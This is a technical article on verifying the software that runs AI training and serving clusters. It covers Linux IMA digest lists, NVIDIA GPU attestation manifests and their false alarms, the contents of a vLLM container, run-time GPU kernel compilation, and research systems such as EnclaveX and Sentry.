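The verifier receives a short log of digest lists and unknown files. In measurement mode, the kernel loads lists without checking their signatures, so the verifier must recognise each list and needs one new value per package version. An operator can avoid this by also turning on appraisal, which makes the kernel refuse any list without a valid signature. The verifier can rely on this check once it has confirmed, through measured boot, that the server started an approved kernel with the right keys and settings.

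Digest lists are faster because they require fewer signature checks and fewer operations on the TPM, which is slow. If a package contains 40 programs and libraries, the server extends the TPM and checks a signature once instead of up to 40 times. Digest lists can also make the final register value predictable. In *A Simple Protocol for Remote Attestation of System Integrity*, Sassu (2018) proposed loading all the lists at start-up, so that the order in which programs later run doesn't affect the value. The TPM could then tie a key to that value, as it can for boot measurements. Files that change during normal use make the value harder to predict, and Sassu suggested additional access controls for these files.

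In exchange, the operator loses information. Sassu later proposed a similar feature for the main Linux kernel, which would take digests from the signed package headers that distributors already ship. *[PATCH v6 00/15] integrity* acknowledges that IMA would no longer report which packaged files a server used, or when. If an intruder ran a network scanner that was already installed, the log would show only that the server had loaded the scanner's digest list. The lists are also kept in kernel memory, so openEuler relies on other protections to stop an attacker from changing them.

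### Old versions and stolen keys

Suppose a distributor has released a library twelve times under one key, and the first nine releases have a serious flaw. An operator with a hash list can approve only the last three, while one who trusts the key accepts all twelve. An intruder with administrator rights can then reinstall a flawed release with its original signature, and it will pass the signature check. TSR's majority vote doesn't prevent this, because it checks whether a package is current when TSR downloads it, not when a server runs the program.

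Keylime's documentation warns of such downgrades and adds that signatures don't protect against renaming. A signature covers a file's contents but not its path, so an intruder could replace a monitoring program with a different signed program under the same name. A hash list that pairs each path with its digests would detect the swap.

In the discussion of Sassu's kernel proposal, Snowberg (2024), an Oracle engineer, asked how an operator could block a signed program later found to have a flaw. He argued that signature checks alone essentially guarantee that a file came from the distributor. To keep out programs with known flaws, someone has to replace the signing keys regularly or keep adding the hashes of vulnerable programs to the kernel's list of banned files.

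A ban list brings back some of the work that signatures were supposed to remove. But if an operator is late in updating it, vulnerable servers pass, whereas a late update to an allowlist makes healthy servers fail. Letting some vulnerable servers pass may be preferable for a training cluster that can't tolerate false alarms, as long as somebody maintains the ban list.

Replacing keys is a blunter remedy because the distributor has to sign all current files again, and every server has to install the new signatures before the verifier stops accepting the old key. Fedora's setup tool looks for a separate key for each Fedora release, but only one for each major version of Red Hat's distribution. Red Hat supports a major version for about ten years, so one key may cover years of flawed builds.

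Digest lists give the operator a more precise tool. Sassu (2024) pointed out that deleting an old list removes its programs from the kernel's records, and he had written a plugin that deletes old lists at each upgrade. But an old list still has a valid signature, so an intruder might load it again. Sassu suggested that developers could probably add a way to prevent the kernel from going back to an earlier list.

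A minimum-version rule would be simpler for the operator. *Kettle* (2026), a design for verifiable software builds, has one that accepts listed releases from a chosen version onwards. The verifier needs the version number for each digest, but an IMA file signature doesn't include one. Approvals can also expire.

A stolen signing key is worse than an old build because the thief can approve any program on every server that trusts the key. Ozga and colleagues cite past leaks of major distributions' signing keys, which they say affected millions of users. An independently kept hash list would still reject the thief's program. A list that a script generates from the distributor's repository offers less protection, because if the thief can also place a package there, the script will add its digest automatically. Neither signatures nor hash lists help if an attacker corrupts the source code or build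 system before the distributor signs the result, so some operators also require evidence of how a binary was built.

### Attesting properties instead of files

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) had earlier proposed a more radical way to escape changing digests, in which machines attest how a program behaves instead of which program it is. The program runs inside a language virtual machine, such as Java's, which can enforce a rule about where the program may send data and report to the verifier that it is enforcing the rule. A new version of the program then needs no new approval, though the verifier still identifies the virtual machine by its digest. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and tried it with a peer-to-peer protocol and a distributed computing application.

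*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, instead proposes translating the properties that a verifier demands into software configurations and back again, as Bechtold explains in *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005). A trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a property, for example that it keeps customers' data separate. The verifier sees the certificate but not the digests. This also protects privacy, because the digests would reveal which operating system a machine runs, and a service could use that to shut out a competitor's product.

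The list of approved configurations still exists, but the third party now keeps it. Every update creates a configuration that somebody has to examine, and judging whether code has a security property takes far longer than hashing it. Old certificates create the same downgrade problem as old signatures. Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues (2009), in *A Practical Property-based Bootstrap Architecture*, offered a solution that works even when the machine's owner is untrustworthy. Other researchers designed a version without the third party, but somebody must still decide which configurations qualify.

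Hashes probably remained the norm because they require little agreement. Any two parties who hash the same file get the same result, whereas nobody has settled what trustworthy behaviour means for a whole operating system. Supervision by a language virtual machine also covers only the code that runs inside it, which leaves out GPU drivers and the compiled libraries that do most of the computation in machine learning. A distributor's signature is a modest kind of property certificate. It certifies only where a file came from, so a distributor can issue one automatically for every file it ships, without judging what the file does.

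## NVIDIA's reference values for GPU drivers and firmware

A server's TPM and IMA log record what its main processors load, but a GPU has small processors of its own that run separate firmware. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, can sign a report of their own state. NVIDIA publishes the approved values for that report, so the operator doesn't have to compile this part of the allowlist.

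A cloud provider assigns the GPU to a confidential VM. A remote party then checks the processor's signed measurement of the VM and the GPU's own report (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

### How a verifier checks a GPU

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure on an H100, a Hopper GPU, partly by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's software:

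1. The verifier generates a random 32-byte nonce.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The chain links the key that signs reports to an identity key fused into the chip, and that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver can't substitute another.
3. It asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificates are still good.
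4. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of its driver and its VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). The verifier checks the nonce and the signature.
5. The verifier uses the two versions to look up two manifests. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each and asks the revocation service about the signing certificates.
6. It compares the records with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

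The GPU derives its signing key partly from measurements of its firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists every check in the result, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

Once the GPU passes attestation, software in the VM can switch it to its ready state. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that CUDA programs, which use the GPU for computation, can run only after attestation has succeeded. Because the VM controls the change to the ready state, a remote customer also needs evidence that the VM is running the right software.

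The driver and VBIOS manifests cover different records, and verification fails if both define a value for the same record. The operator therefore approves driver and VBIOS versions separately, and the manifests don't show which versions work together. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations, but the checks in the attestation result don't cover them, so the operator has to add a rule that accepts only those combinations.

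### Finding the right manifest

NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS. It hosts them on its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, according to its introduction to the service. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives the naming rules. A driver manifest's name contains the GPU chip and driver version, as in `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.90.07`, where GH100 is the Hopper chip. VBIOS names are longer because firmware differs between boards. In `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001`, the last part corresponds to VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01.

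The IETF's wiki shows how a verifier can get all of these names, along with the date of the last change, through a single web request to the service's discovery endpoint. According to NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs*, anyone can request the list without logging in and filter it by device type or file format. Access to the manifests themselves is more restricted. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025.

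An operator can check the list before upgrading and wait if the new version has no manifest. The operator still has to decide which of the listed versions to accept, as Meta does with VBIOS versions for WhatsApp.

NVIDIA can withdraw a driver or firmware version by revoking the certificate that signed its manifest. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells operators who see a revoked manifest to switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the attestation result.

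### Network cards and switches

GPU manifests are XML files in an older format called SWID. For network cards, NVIDIA uses the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a compact binary format that the IETF is standardising. In April 2025 only one product, the ConnectX-7 card, had CoRIM files. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now also lists ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

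The ConnectX-7 manifest that the IETF examined contains one version number and four SHA-512 digests as reference values for firmware version 28.39.4082. NVIDIA's files follow the sixth draft of the CoRIM specification. The seventh draft dropped two outer labels, so the IETF's example removes them before its tool reads the file. A verifier written for the newer draft could reject a genuine manifest just because it has these labels.

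The switches that connect GPUs within a server still had SWID manifests in April 2025. NVIDIA has since added attestation to a newer switch chip, NVLink6. It also publishes TPM reference values for its complete systems, but its *TPM Reference Measurements* limits these to platform configuration registers (PCRs) that hold the same value on every machine. Customers have to produce their own reference values for PCRs that depend on their configuration.

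### Local checking and NVIDIA's remote service

The verifier can compare the values itself or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS fetches the manifests, performs the checks and returns a signed token, which a relying party can verify without handling manifests. NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave. The service collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, and NVIDIA says it deletes this data when it no longer needs it.

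NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still uses NVIDIA's manifest and revocation services. A cluster with no internet connection can't use the verifier without some local copy of both.

NVIDIA calls its remote service the "most secure" option. That makes sense for a customer outside the VM, because a compromised VM could forge a passing result from a verifier running inside it. The advantage is smaller if the operator runs the verifier on a separate machine that the relying party already trusts.

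The remote service also adds a point of failure. Intel's attestation service checks the confidential VM itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS (Intel, 2026). If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, not even for the VM, and the nonce may expire if the delay is long. Intel's optional local GPU verifier avoids the call to NRAS but still gets its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA.

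### What the "driver" measurement leaves out

An NVIDIA driver release includes kernel modules, which run in the VM's operating system and load firmware onto the GPU, and user-space libraries, which give CUDA programs access to the GPU. The driver manifest covers the firmware but not the kernel modules.

A developer found by accident that NVIDIA's driver check still passed after they had compiled and loaded a modified kernel module. They asked about it on NVIDIA's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

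NVIDIA's introduction to its manifest service lists what GPU attestation measures: the hardware configuration, the firmware and VBIOS, the initialisation state, the runtime state, the driver's microcode, and some signed proprietary data. The list mentions neither kernel modules nor CUDA libraries. This suggests that attestation doesn't cover CUDA libraries, and the inference is strong because those libraries run on the CPU, in memory that the GPU can't read directly.

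| Component | Where it runs | Covered by the GPU's report? | Who supplies the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | GPU | Yes | NVIDIA, in the VBIOS manifest |
| Firmware loaded by the driver | GPU | Yes | NVIDIA, in the driver manifest |
| NVIDIA kernel modules | Confidential VM | No | Whoever builds or signs the VM's software |
| CUDA libraries | Confidential VM | No (inferred) | Whoever builds the VM or container image |

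A "driver version" of 550.90.07 in an attestation result therefore means that the GPU is running the firmware from that release, but the kernel module could be something else. The module negotiates the keys that protect traffic between the VM and the GPU, so a malicious module could give those keys to the cloud provider while the GPU's report stayed correct.

The VM has to provide the missing evidence. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only GPU drivers with a valid signature from the distribution. This blocks home-made modules but, like other signature checks, may accept an old driver with a known flaw. A digest is more exact than a signature. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the driver exists only inside the VM, and the operator must register the digest of the VM's image before a key server releases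 production keys.

With a fixed image, a driver update therefore changes two reference values. NVIDIA publishes the new driver manifest, and the operator must build the new image and approve its digest. If the operator approves the digest late, the VM fails attestation even though the GPU passes. CUDA libraries inside a container add digests that NVIDIA's manifests don't cover.

### A memory repair that looked like tampering

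The clearest documented false alarm began with a memory repair on Hopper GPUs. These GPUs have several channels of HBM3, a fast type of memory mounted beside the processor. When a channel is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostic process can permanently disable it by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, so the customer doesn't have to return it.

The repair changes the hardware state that the GPU measures, and older drivers didn't recognise the new state as legitimate. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that repaired GPUs might fail attestation with a measurement mismatch under five drivers: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Version 550.127.05 fixed the problem. The advisory's title omits 550.113 because it ends the affected range at 550.90.12.

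Such a failure is hard to diagnose. One GPU can fail while another in the same server, with the same driver and VBIOS, passes. An operator might expect to see the same result if someone had tampered with one of them. The advisory says the failure isn't a vulnerability and suggests that operators cite the advisory when they explain the failure to their security teams.

An operator who didn't know about the advisory could easily reject a good GPU. For a mismatch, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends resetting the device, reloading the driver and trying again, then no longer using the device if the failure persists. Resetting a GPU doesn't undo a blown fuse, so an operator following the guide would take the repaired GPU out of service, even though the repair was meant to avoid needless returns.

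Another known issue that Google Cloud lists for its confidential VMs is a mismatch in the measurement record at index 9. Google doesn't give the cause, but it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. Until then, customers have to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM doesn't help. An automated system that responds to a failed GPU with an ordinary reboot therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

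Sometimes the manifest is missing. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a forum user cited a report that NVIDIA's service had no manifest for one VBIOS version of the H200, another Hopper GPU, and found a manifest only for a different version. This user report does not confirm a fault, but NVIDIA's guide lists failed lookups among the common errors and suggests that the version may not support confidential computing.

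### What false alarms cost a cluster

A large training job usually needs all its nodes at once, so even a small error rate can stop it from starting. Suppose each node has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing attestation wrongly, and the failures are independent. The chance that all the nodes in a 1,000-node job pass is:

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

So the job starts cleanly only 37 per cent of the time, even though each check is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The same formula gives the chance for other cluster sizes and error rates:

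| False failures per node | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the 0.1 per cent applies to each GPU and every node has eight, the 1,000-node job passes only about once in 3,000 attempts.

If nodes fail independently, keeping five spares raises the chance of finding 1,000 that pass above 99.9 per cent. The job can then start, though the operator loses some capacity and has to investigate about one node per attempt.

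Real failures are rarely independent, because nodes in a cluster share software, hardware and services. If false alarms came only from bad updates, and one update in a thousand made every node fail, each node's chance of a false failure would still be 0.1 per cent, but the whole job would pass 99.9 per cent of the time. Spare nodes of the same kind would not help in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, because they would fail too.

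NVIDIA's release notes describe a fault of this type, although it affects start-up and not attestation. A driver in the 580 series fails to initialise on certain Hopper GPUs whose VBIOS is older than a given version. An operator who installed it across a cluster of such GPUs would lose the use of them all at once. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also says that operators who use confidential computing with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for Hopper server boards can't roll back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

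A whole cluster can fail attestation even when nobody has changed its machines. On 5 August 2025, NVIDIA changed how clients log in to the manifest service, which broke compatibility with earlier versions of its verification tools. Expiring certificates can cause the same problem. In a sample result from Intel for Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, the VBIOS manifest's certificate expires on 17 October 2027 and the driver manifest's on 8 December 2027. Unless NVIDIA signs those manifests again, clusters still using these versions would start to fail on the first date.

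Operators can catch many bad updates by trying them on a few nodes first. This works well for a missing manifest, which affects every node with that version, but less well for a problem like the HBM3 repair, which affects only nodes with a repaired GPU. If 1 per cent of nodes contain one, a test on 20 randomly chosen nodes has an 82 per cent chance of including none. A repaired GPU also fails every attempt under an affected driver, so retrying doesn't help.

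### Relying on a list that the vendor keeps

NVIDIA's manifests solve much of the maintenance problem that Keylime's users face. For 1,000 identical Hopper servers, each with eight GPUs and four switches, three manifests cover all 12,000 devices: one for the driver, one for the VBIOS and one for the switch firmware. NVIDIA produces the reference values from the same build as the software, so nobody has to rush to hash an update after its release.

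NVIDIA is also clearly responsible for correcting mistakes. It fixed the HBM3 problem in a driver release, and affected operators only had to upgrade. They couldn't have fixed it themselves, because only NVIDIA can sign a new manifest. They could have configured a local verifier to ignore the failing record, but the verifier would then have accepted any value there, including one caused by tampering.

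Passing attestation also depends on NVIDIA's judgement of its own firmware, most of which is closed source. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU on their test system left most control-message metadata unencrypted, so a malicious host could observe the sequence of commands and possibly reorder or repeat them. A GPU with such a weakness can still match its manifests. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

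Operators depend just as heavily on NVIDIA commercially. NVIDIA signs and hosts the manifests and decides when to revoke them. A company also needs a commercial licence to include NVIDIA's attestation software in a paid service. If NVIDIA revokes a manifest because of a serious flaw, every cluster running that version will start to fail attestation as soon as its verifiers detect the revocation. That may be the safest outcome, but operators can't control when it happens.

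NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which large or isolated sites can run on their own premises to store copies of manifests and revocation data. It protects the cluster from an outage at NVIDIA, though customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. A site that rarely refreshes its stored revocation data may keep accepting firmware that NVIDIA has withdrawn.

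## A model-serving container built on PyTorch and vLLM

NVIDIA's manifests cover the GPU's firmware but not the software that runs above it, including the program that answers users' requests. That program usually runs in a container, which packages it with the libraries and system files it needs. Several organisations write the container's contents, and the operator has to list them.

vLLM is an open-source program that loads a language model onto GPUs and serves it over a network. It is the most widely used program of its kind, according to Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, and users download its container images more than 2.5 million times a month.

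### The layers of one official image

The example here is `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.29.0`, from the second half of 2026. vLLM's *v0.29.0* lists it as the default image for CUDA 13.0, a version of NVIDIA's GPU computing platform. Luu describes how the project builds its images in stages. A base stage supplies the CUDA tools, and a build stage compiles vLLM into wheels, Python's installable package files. A runtime stage installs the wheels and their dependencies, and a final step adds the command that starts the server.

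| Part | Who builds it | Form | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system (Ubuntu 22.04) | Canonical | Compiled programs and libraries, scripts | When vLLM rebuilds the image with new fixes |
| CUDA user libraries | NVIDIA | Compiled libraries that contain GPU code | Default moved from 12.9 to 13.0 in v0.20.0 |
| PyTorch | PyTorch project | Compiled libraries, GPU code, Python source | Two new versions between v0.12.0 and v0.20.0 |
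| Attention and communication libraries | NVIDIA and open-source projects | Compiled libraries, GPU code, source that compiles on the machine | Irregularly |
| vLLM | vLLM project | Python source, compiled extensions | About every 12 days |
| Configuration | Operator | Arguments, environment variables, files | At any restart |
| Model weights | The model's developer | Data | When the operator changes the model |

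PyTorch is the machine learning framework that vLLM runs on. Attention libraries, such as FlashInfer, speed up the step in which a model relates each word to the others. Communication libraries, such as NVIDIA's NIXL, move data between GPUs. vLLM 0.29.0 uses FlashInfer 0.6.18 and NIXL 1.3.2.

PyPI Stats' *vllm* lists more than 40 direct dependencies for v0.12.0, and many of these bring in further packages. vLLM's release notes don't include a file count for the image. On PyPI, Python's public package index, the x86-64 wheel of vLLM 0.33.0 is 336 megabytes. A user in the forum thread *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?* put the whole official image at 12.64 gigabytes. The serving program itself therefore probably accounts for only a few per cent of the bytes an operator has to approve.

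One digest can still cover all of them. A container image consists of layers, and a short manifest lists each layer's digest. The image's digest is the hash of that manifest, so changing any file in any layer changes the image's digest. However, this digest covers only the image as downloaded. The container software then unpacks the layers and normally puts a writable layer on top, where a process with enough rights can replace a file without changing the image's digest. The operator has to make the files read-only, or have the operating system check them as the server reads them, before the digest is good evidence of what a running container contains.

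Two rows of the table, the model weights and the settings, cover items outside the image. The commands in vLLM's *Using Docker* mount the weights from a directory on the host and pass the settings as arguments and environment variables. The GPU driver is also outside the image. NVIDIA's container software supplies the driver's user-space libraries from the host when the container starts, so the same image can run with different driver code on two machines.

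### How many releases and how many builds

PyPI lists 26 vLLM releases from 0.13.0 (December 2025) to 0.28.0, of which sixteen were regular releases and ten were patches. The numbering has since reached 0.33.0, so the project made at least 31 releases in twelve months if it skipped no numbers. Version 0.29.0 contains 594 code changes, and Luu counted 1,918 for June 2026.

Luu lists 11 images and seven wheels per vLLM release. Eight of the images are for NVIDIA GPUs, one for each combination of two CUDA versions, two processor types and two Ubuntu versions. The other three are for AMD GPUs and machines without a GPU, and vLLM has since added one for Intel GPUs. With 11 images per release, 31 releases a year produce 341 digests, but an operator with one type of server needs only 31 of them.

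PyTorch has more variants because it compiles a separate wheel for each version of Python. The package page for vLLM (2026) 0.21.0 lists five supported Python versions, from 3.10 to 3.14. A single vLLM wheel works with all five, but covering them with one PyTorch version, for two CUDA versions and two processor types, takes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 wheels, not counting those for AMD or Intel GPUs. An official image includes only one PyTorch build, but a cluster where people install their own packages could contain all 20.

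Version numbers are a poor substitute for digests. After a bug in PyTorch 2.10.0 caused errors, vLLM told users to reinstall 2.10.0 because PyTorch had published an updated wheel under the same number. Other companies also build their own images of vLLM:

- NVIDIA's *vLLM* lists ten signed builds dated between 30 December 2025 and 27 July 2026, each with one digest per processor type. Two of them appeared on the same day, about six hours apart. The compressed x86-64 image grew from 5.5 to 9.5 gigabytes over the period.
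- SUSE rebuilds vLLM on its own Linux distribution. Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3* describes revision 5.3 of the image for vLLM 0.13.0, so this one version of vLLM has had several digests from a single company.
- Red Hat's *Release notes* cover separate images for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and IBM chips, and Red Hat publishes its security updates as new images.

All of these are legitimate, and a policy that specifies "vLLM 0.13.0" doesn't distinguish between them. A verifier also can't easily trace the official wheels to their source code. According to PyPI, the vLLM project uploaded none of the files for 0.33.0 with provenance metadata, the signed record of where a file came from.

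vLLM's dependencies can change even when vLLM does not. Luu recalls tests that passed on a Monday and crashed on a Wednesday because the build had picked up a version of FlashInfer released in between. The project now uses lock files, which fix the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. It updates them deliberately and reruns all its tests each time. Without a lock file, two people who follow the same installation instructions two days apart can end up with different files.

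### Code that exists in no release

A complete list of the image's files would still miss some of the code that runs. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, and has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system. Some of vLLM's GPU kernels arrive as finished machine code, but the server may create others after it starts:

- `torch.compile`, a part of PyTorch, records the operations that a model performs, merges those that can run together, and generates new source code for them.
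- Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels, turns this source code into machine code for the GPU in the server. It does the same for kernels that vLLM's developers wrote by hand.
- NVIDIA's driver has its own compiler. A library can include a kernel in PTX, an intermediate code, and the driver translates it for any GPU that the library has no machine code for. One build command in vLLM's documentation requests machine code for two GPU generations and PTX for the newer one, so later GPUs would depend on the driver to finish the job.

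Autotuning adds more variation. The software times several versions of a kernel on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. Which version is fastest depends on the type of GPU and the size of the task, and small timing differences can lead two identical servers to keep different versions. Neither version is wrong, but nobody can publish a reference value in advance for the one a server will keep.

By default, each new vLLM container starts with an empty cache and recompiles its model. The documentation suggests keeping the cache on a storage volume that later containers can reuse. The installation instructions for 0.33.0 add a command, `vllm download-kernels`, which fetches precompiled kernels for a faster start. These kernels exist as files before the server runs, but the command fetches them after installation, and the checksums on the package page cover only the release's three files, not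 the kernels.

IMA does little to protect GPU kernels, because a kernel is data that a program reads and passes to the driver, and Keylime's suggested policy excludes data. NVIDIA's signed report doesn't list kernels either. Someone who can write to a shared cache could therefore replace a kernel with one that alters the model's answers, and every digest the verifier receives would still be correct.

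An operator can avoid this by compiling the kernels in advance. They start the server once on each type of GPU, save the cache, and add it to a read-only image with its own digest. Meta keeps a logged cache of kernels for WhatsApp's AI service. The drawback is the number of builds. vLLM's nightly tests cover 17 combinations of model and hardware, and an operator who ran all of them and took a release every two weeks would have to produce 17 × 26 = 442 caches a year. Changing certain settings also invalidates a cache, and the server must then refuse to start rather than compile new kernels if the guarantee is to hold.

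Another approach is to approve the compilers and all their inputs. If an approved image contains the compilers and the source code, the settings are also approved, and the cache starts empty and only the server can write to it, then any kernel the server compiles comes from approved inputs, and the verifier doesn't need the kernel's digest. But every container has to compile its kernels again, and the compilers stay on a production machine where an intruder could use them. Reusing a cache saves time but requires trusting everyone who has written to it. vLLM limits this risk on its own build machines, where every builder can read a shared compiler cache but only main-branch builders can write to it.

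The strictest policy forbids run-time compilation. vLLM's `--enforce-eager` option turns off `torch.compile`, but the hand-written Triton kernels still compile when the server first uses them, so the operator also has to precompile or replace those. Replacing them makes the server slower. According to the v0.29.0 release notes, moving one small preparatory task for the Kimi K3 model into a single Triton kernel made that task about seven times faster, and autotuning done as part of vLLM's work on reproducible output cut response time on Blackwell GPUs by 33.6 per cent. An operator could keep the gain from autotuning by tuning in advance and shipping the results as fixed settings.

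For a service with a few models on one type of GPU, precompiling is manageable and gives the verifier something definite to check. With dozens of models, approving the compilers is more realistic.

### Settings that no binary digest covers

Two servers with identical files can behave differently if they are started with different settings. In vLLM v0.29.0, setting `VLLM_ALLREDUCE_USE_FLASHINFER=0` makes the server use different code to add up results across GPUs. Other options select the code for matrix multiplication or turn on request logging. To a user who expects privacy, the logging option matters more than the choice of code.

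The environment variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` can also change which libraries the server loads, because it tells Linux where to look first. The vLLM project traced a crash in v0.17.0 to this variable, which could direct the server to a copy of the CUDA libraries that didn't match its own. The official image has a setting that uses the same mechanism deliberately, to load compatibility libraries that let the server run with an older driver. The image's digest is the same whether or not this setting is on, but a file-level log shows which libraries the server loaded.

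vLLM supports plug-ins for chips such as Google's TPUs and Intel's Gaudi. A plug-in adds code that runs inside the server with access to its prompts and weights. If an operator installs one in the container's writable layer or in an attached directory, the digest of the original image doesn't change. Much of a plug-in is usually Python source, which IMA misses unless the interpreter requests a kernel check.

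The weights can change while the server runs. For reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs, vLLM v0.29.0 lets each worker fetch its share of the new weights directly from other machines. After an update, the digest from the first load no longer matches the weights in use.

The verifier should also check the settings, and it should receive them as readable values rather than as one digest of the whole environment. A single digest would cause constant false alarms because the environment often contains an access token, and each server in a group may have its own address and number. With readable values, the verifier can require exact values for settings that affect security, accept a range for others, ignore the server's number, and reject unrecognized settings.

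Such a policy has to change with vLLM's releases. In v0.13.0, vLLM moved its attention settings from environment variables to command-line arguments, so a verifier that checked only the variables would have missed them. In v0.29.0, FlashInfer's method for adding up results across GPUs became the default, so leaving its variable unset now has a different effect. The verifier therefore has to interpret the settings together with the image's digest.

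### EnclaveX: measuring the application at run time

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built a system that attests the machine learning application separately from the confidential VM around it. They were concerned about administrators of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run containers across a cluster. Such an administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM and read its data, even though the VM would pass attestation. EnclaveX therefore gives decryption keys to the application and not to the VM:

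1. The user attests a configuration service, which runs in protected memory, and gives it a policy with the accepted measurements.
2. The confidential VM starts. Its measured boot covers the guest operating system, including a kernel module that belongs to EnclaveX.
3. The module requests attestation of the GPUs. The configuration service checks the reports from the VM and the GPUs, then issues a signing key to the module.
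4. When the application starts, EnclaveX hashes it, and the module signs the result.
5. The configuration service compares the hash with the policy. If it matches, the service sends the application its keys and its configuration.

The last step also helps secure the settings, because they come from a service the user has attested, not from whoever started the container. EnclaveX disables memory dumps in the guest operating system to stop an administrator from reading the keys out of memory.

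In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200, EnclaveX had no measurable effect on speed compared with an ordinary confidential VM. Confidential computing itself reduced throughput by 63 per cent when the server handled one request at a time and by 35 per cent with batches of 64.

Attesting the VM and GPU took 1.161 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.0147 seconds. The second figure is weak evidence about a real serving container because the test application did nothing except exit, so EnclaveX had almost nothing to hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing ten gigabytes of libraries would take ten seconds. The researchers also report a standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds for the added step. A set of 100 positive times averaging 0.0147 seconds cannot have a standard deviation that large, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

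The prototype skipped some checks. Its processor was a pre-production model whose signature the standard library couldn't verify, and the verifier ignored any H200 measurements it didn't recognise. Schambach and colleagues showed that application-level attestation can work alongside a confidential GPU, but they didn't test how often the policy would need a new hash. With a release every 12 days, those updates could be the larger burden.

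### Sentry: hashing weights and datasets on the GPU

Weights are slow to measure because they are large. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Some systems also load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, so the CPU never has the data to hash.

Sentry computes the digest on the GPU after the weights arrive there. An ordinary hash function processes a file in order, which suits a GPU badly, so Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one digest is left. Sentry compares this digest with one that the model's developer has signed.

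The fastest version hashes the weights in place in memory and was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. For GPT2-XL, the in-place version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, while a simpler version that first copies the weights into one continuous block needed 8.6 gigabytes, as much as the model. Gan and Ghodsi also built a version that produces a digest for each layer, which an operator can use to check that fine-tuning changed only certain layers.

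Datasets are harder to check because training software shuffles them and may mix examples from several providers. Sentry hashes each example, then combines each provider's hashes using a hash function whose result doesn't depend on their order. Sentry checked datasets up to 180 times as fast as a CPU-based check. With small batches, checking took up 13 per cent of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images, down from 41 per cent.

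Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical Merkle digests, so one reference value works for all of them. This digest is different from the SHA-256 checksum that a model's download page might show, and the developer has to sign the digest separately.

Sentry detects changes made before the data reaches GPU memory, and assumes that the machine running the check is secure. It also has the run-time compilation problem, because it compiles its own GPU code on the user's machine with NVIDIA's runtime compiler. A remote verifier relying on Sentry's result would need evidence about Sentry, that compiler and the driver. It would also need a signed report of the result, because Sentry only informs the local user.

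### A list of files or a list of images

For a production service, one digest per tested image is much easier to maintain than a list of individual files. Each type of server needs entries for the current image, the next one during rollout, and perhaps the previous one for rollback. A list of files would need new entries for every file touched by 500 or so code changes, plus every updated dependency, and would still allow untested combinations.

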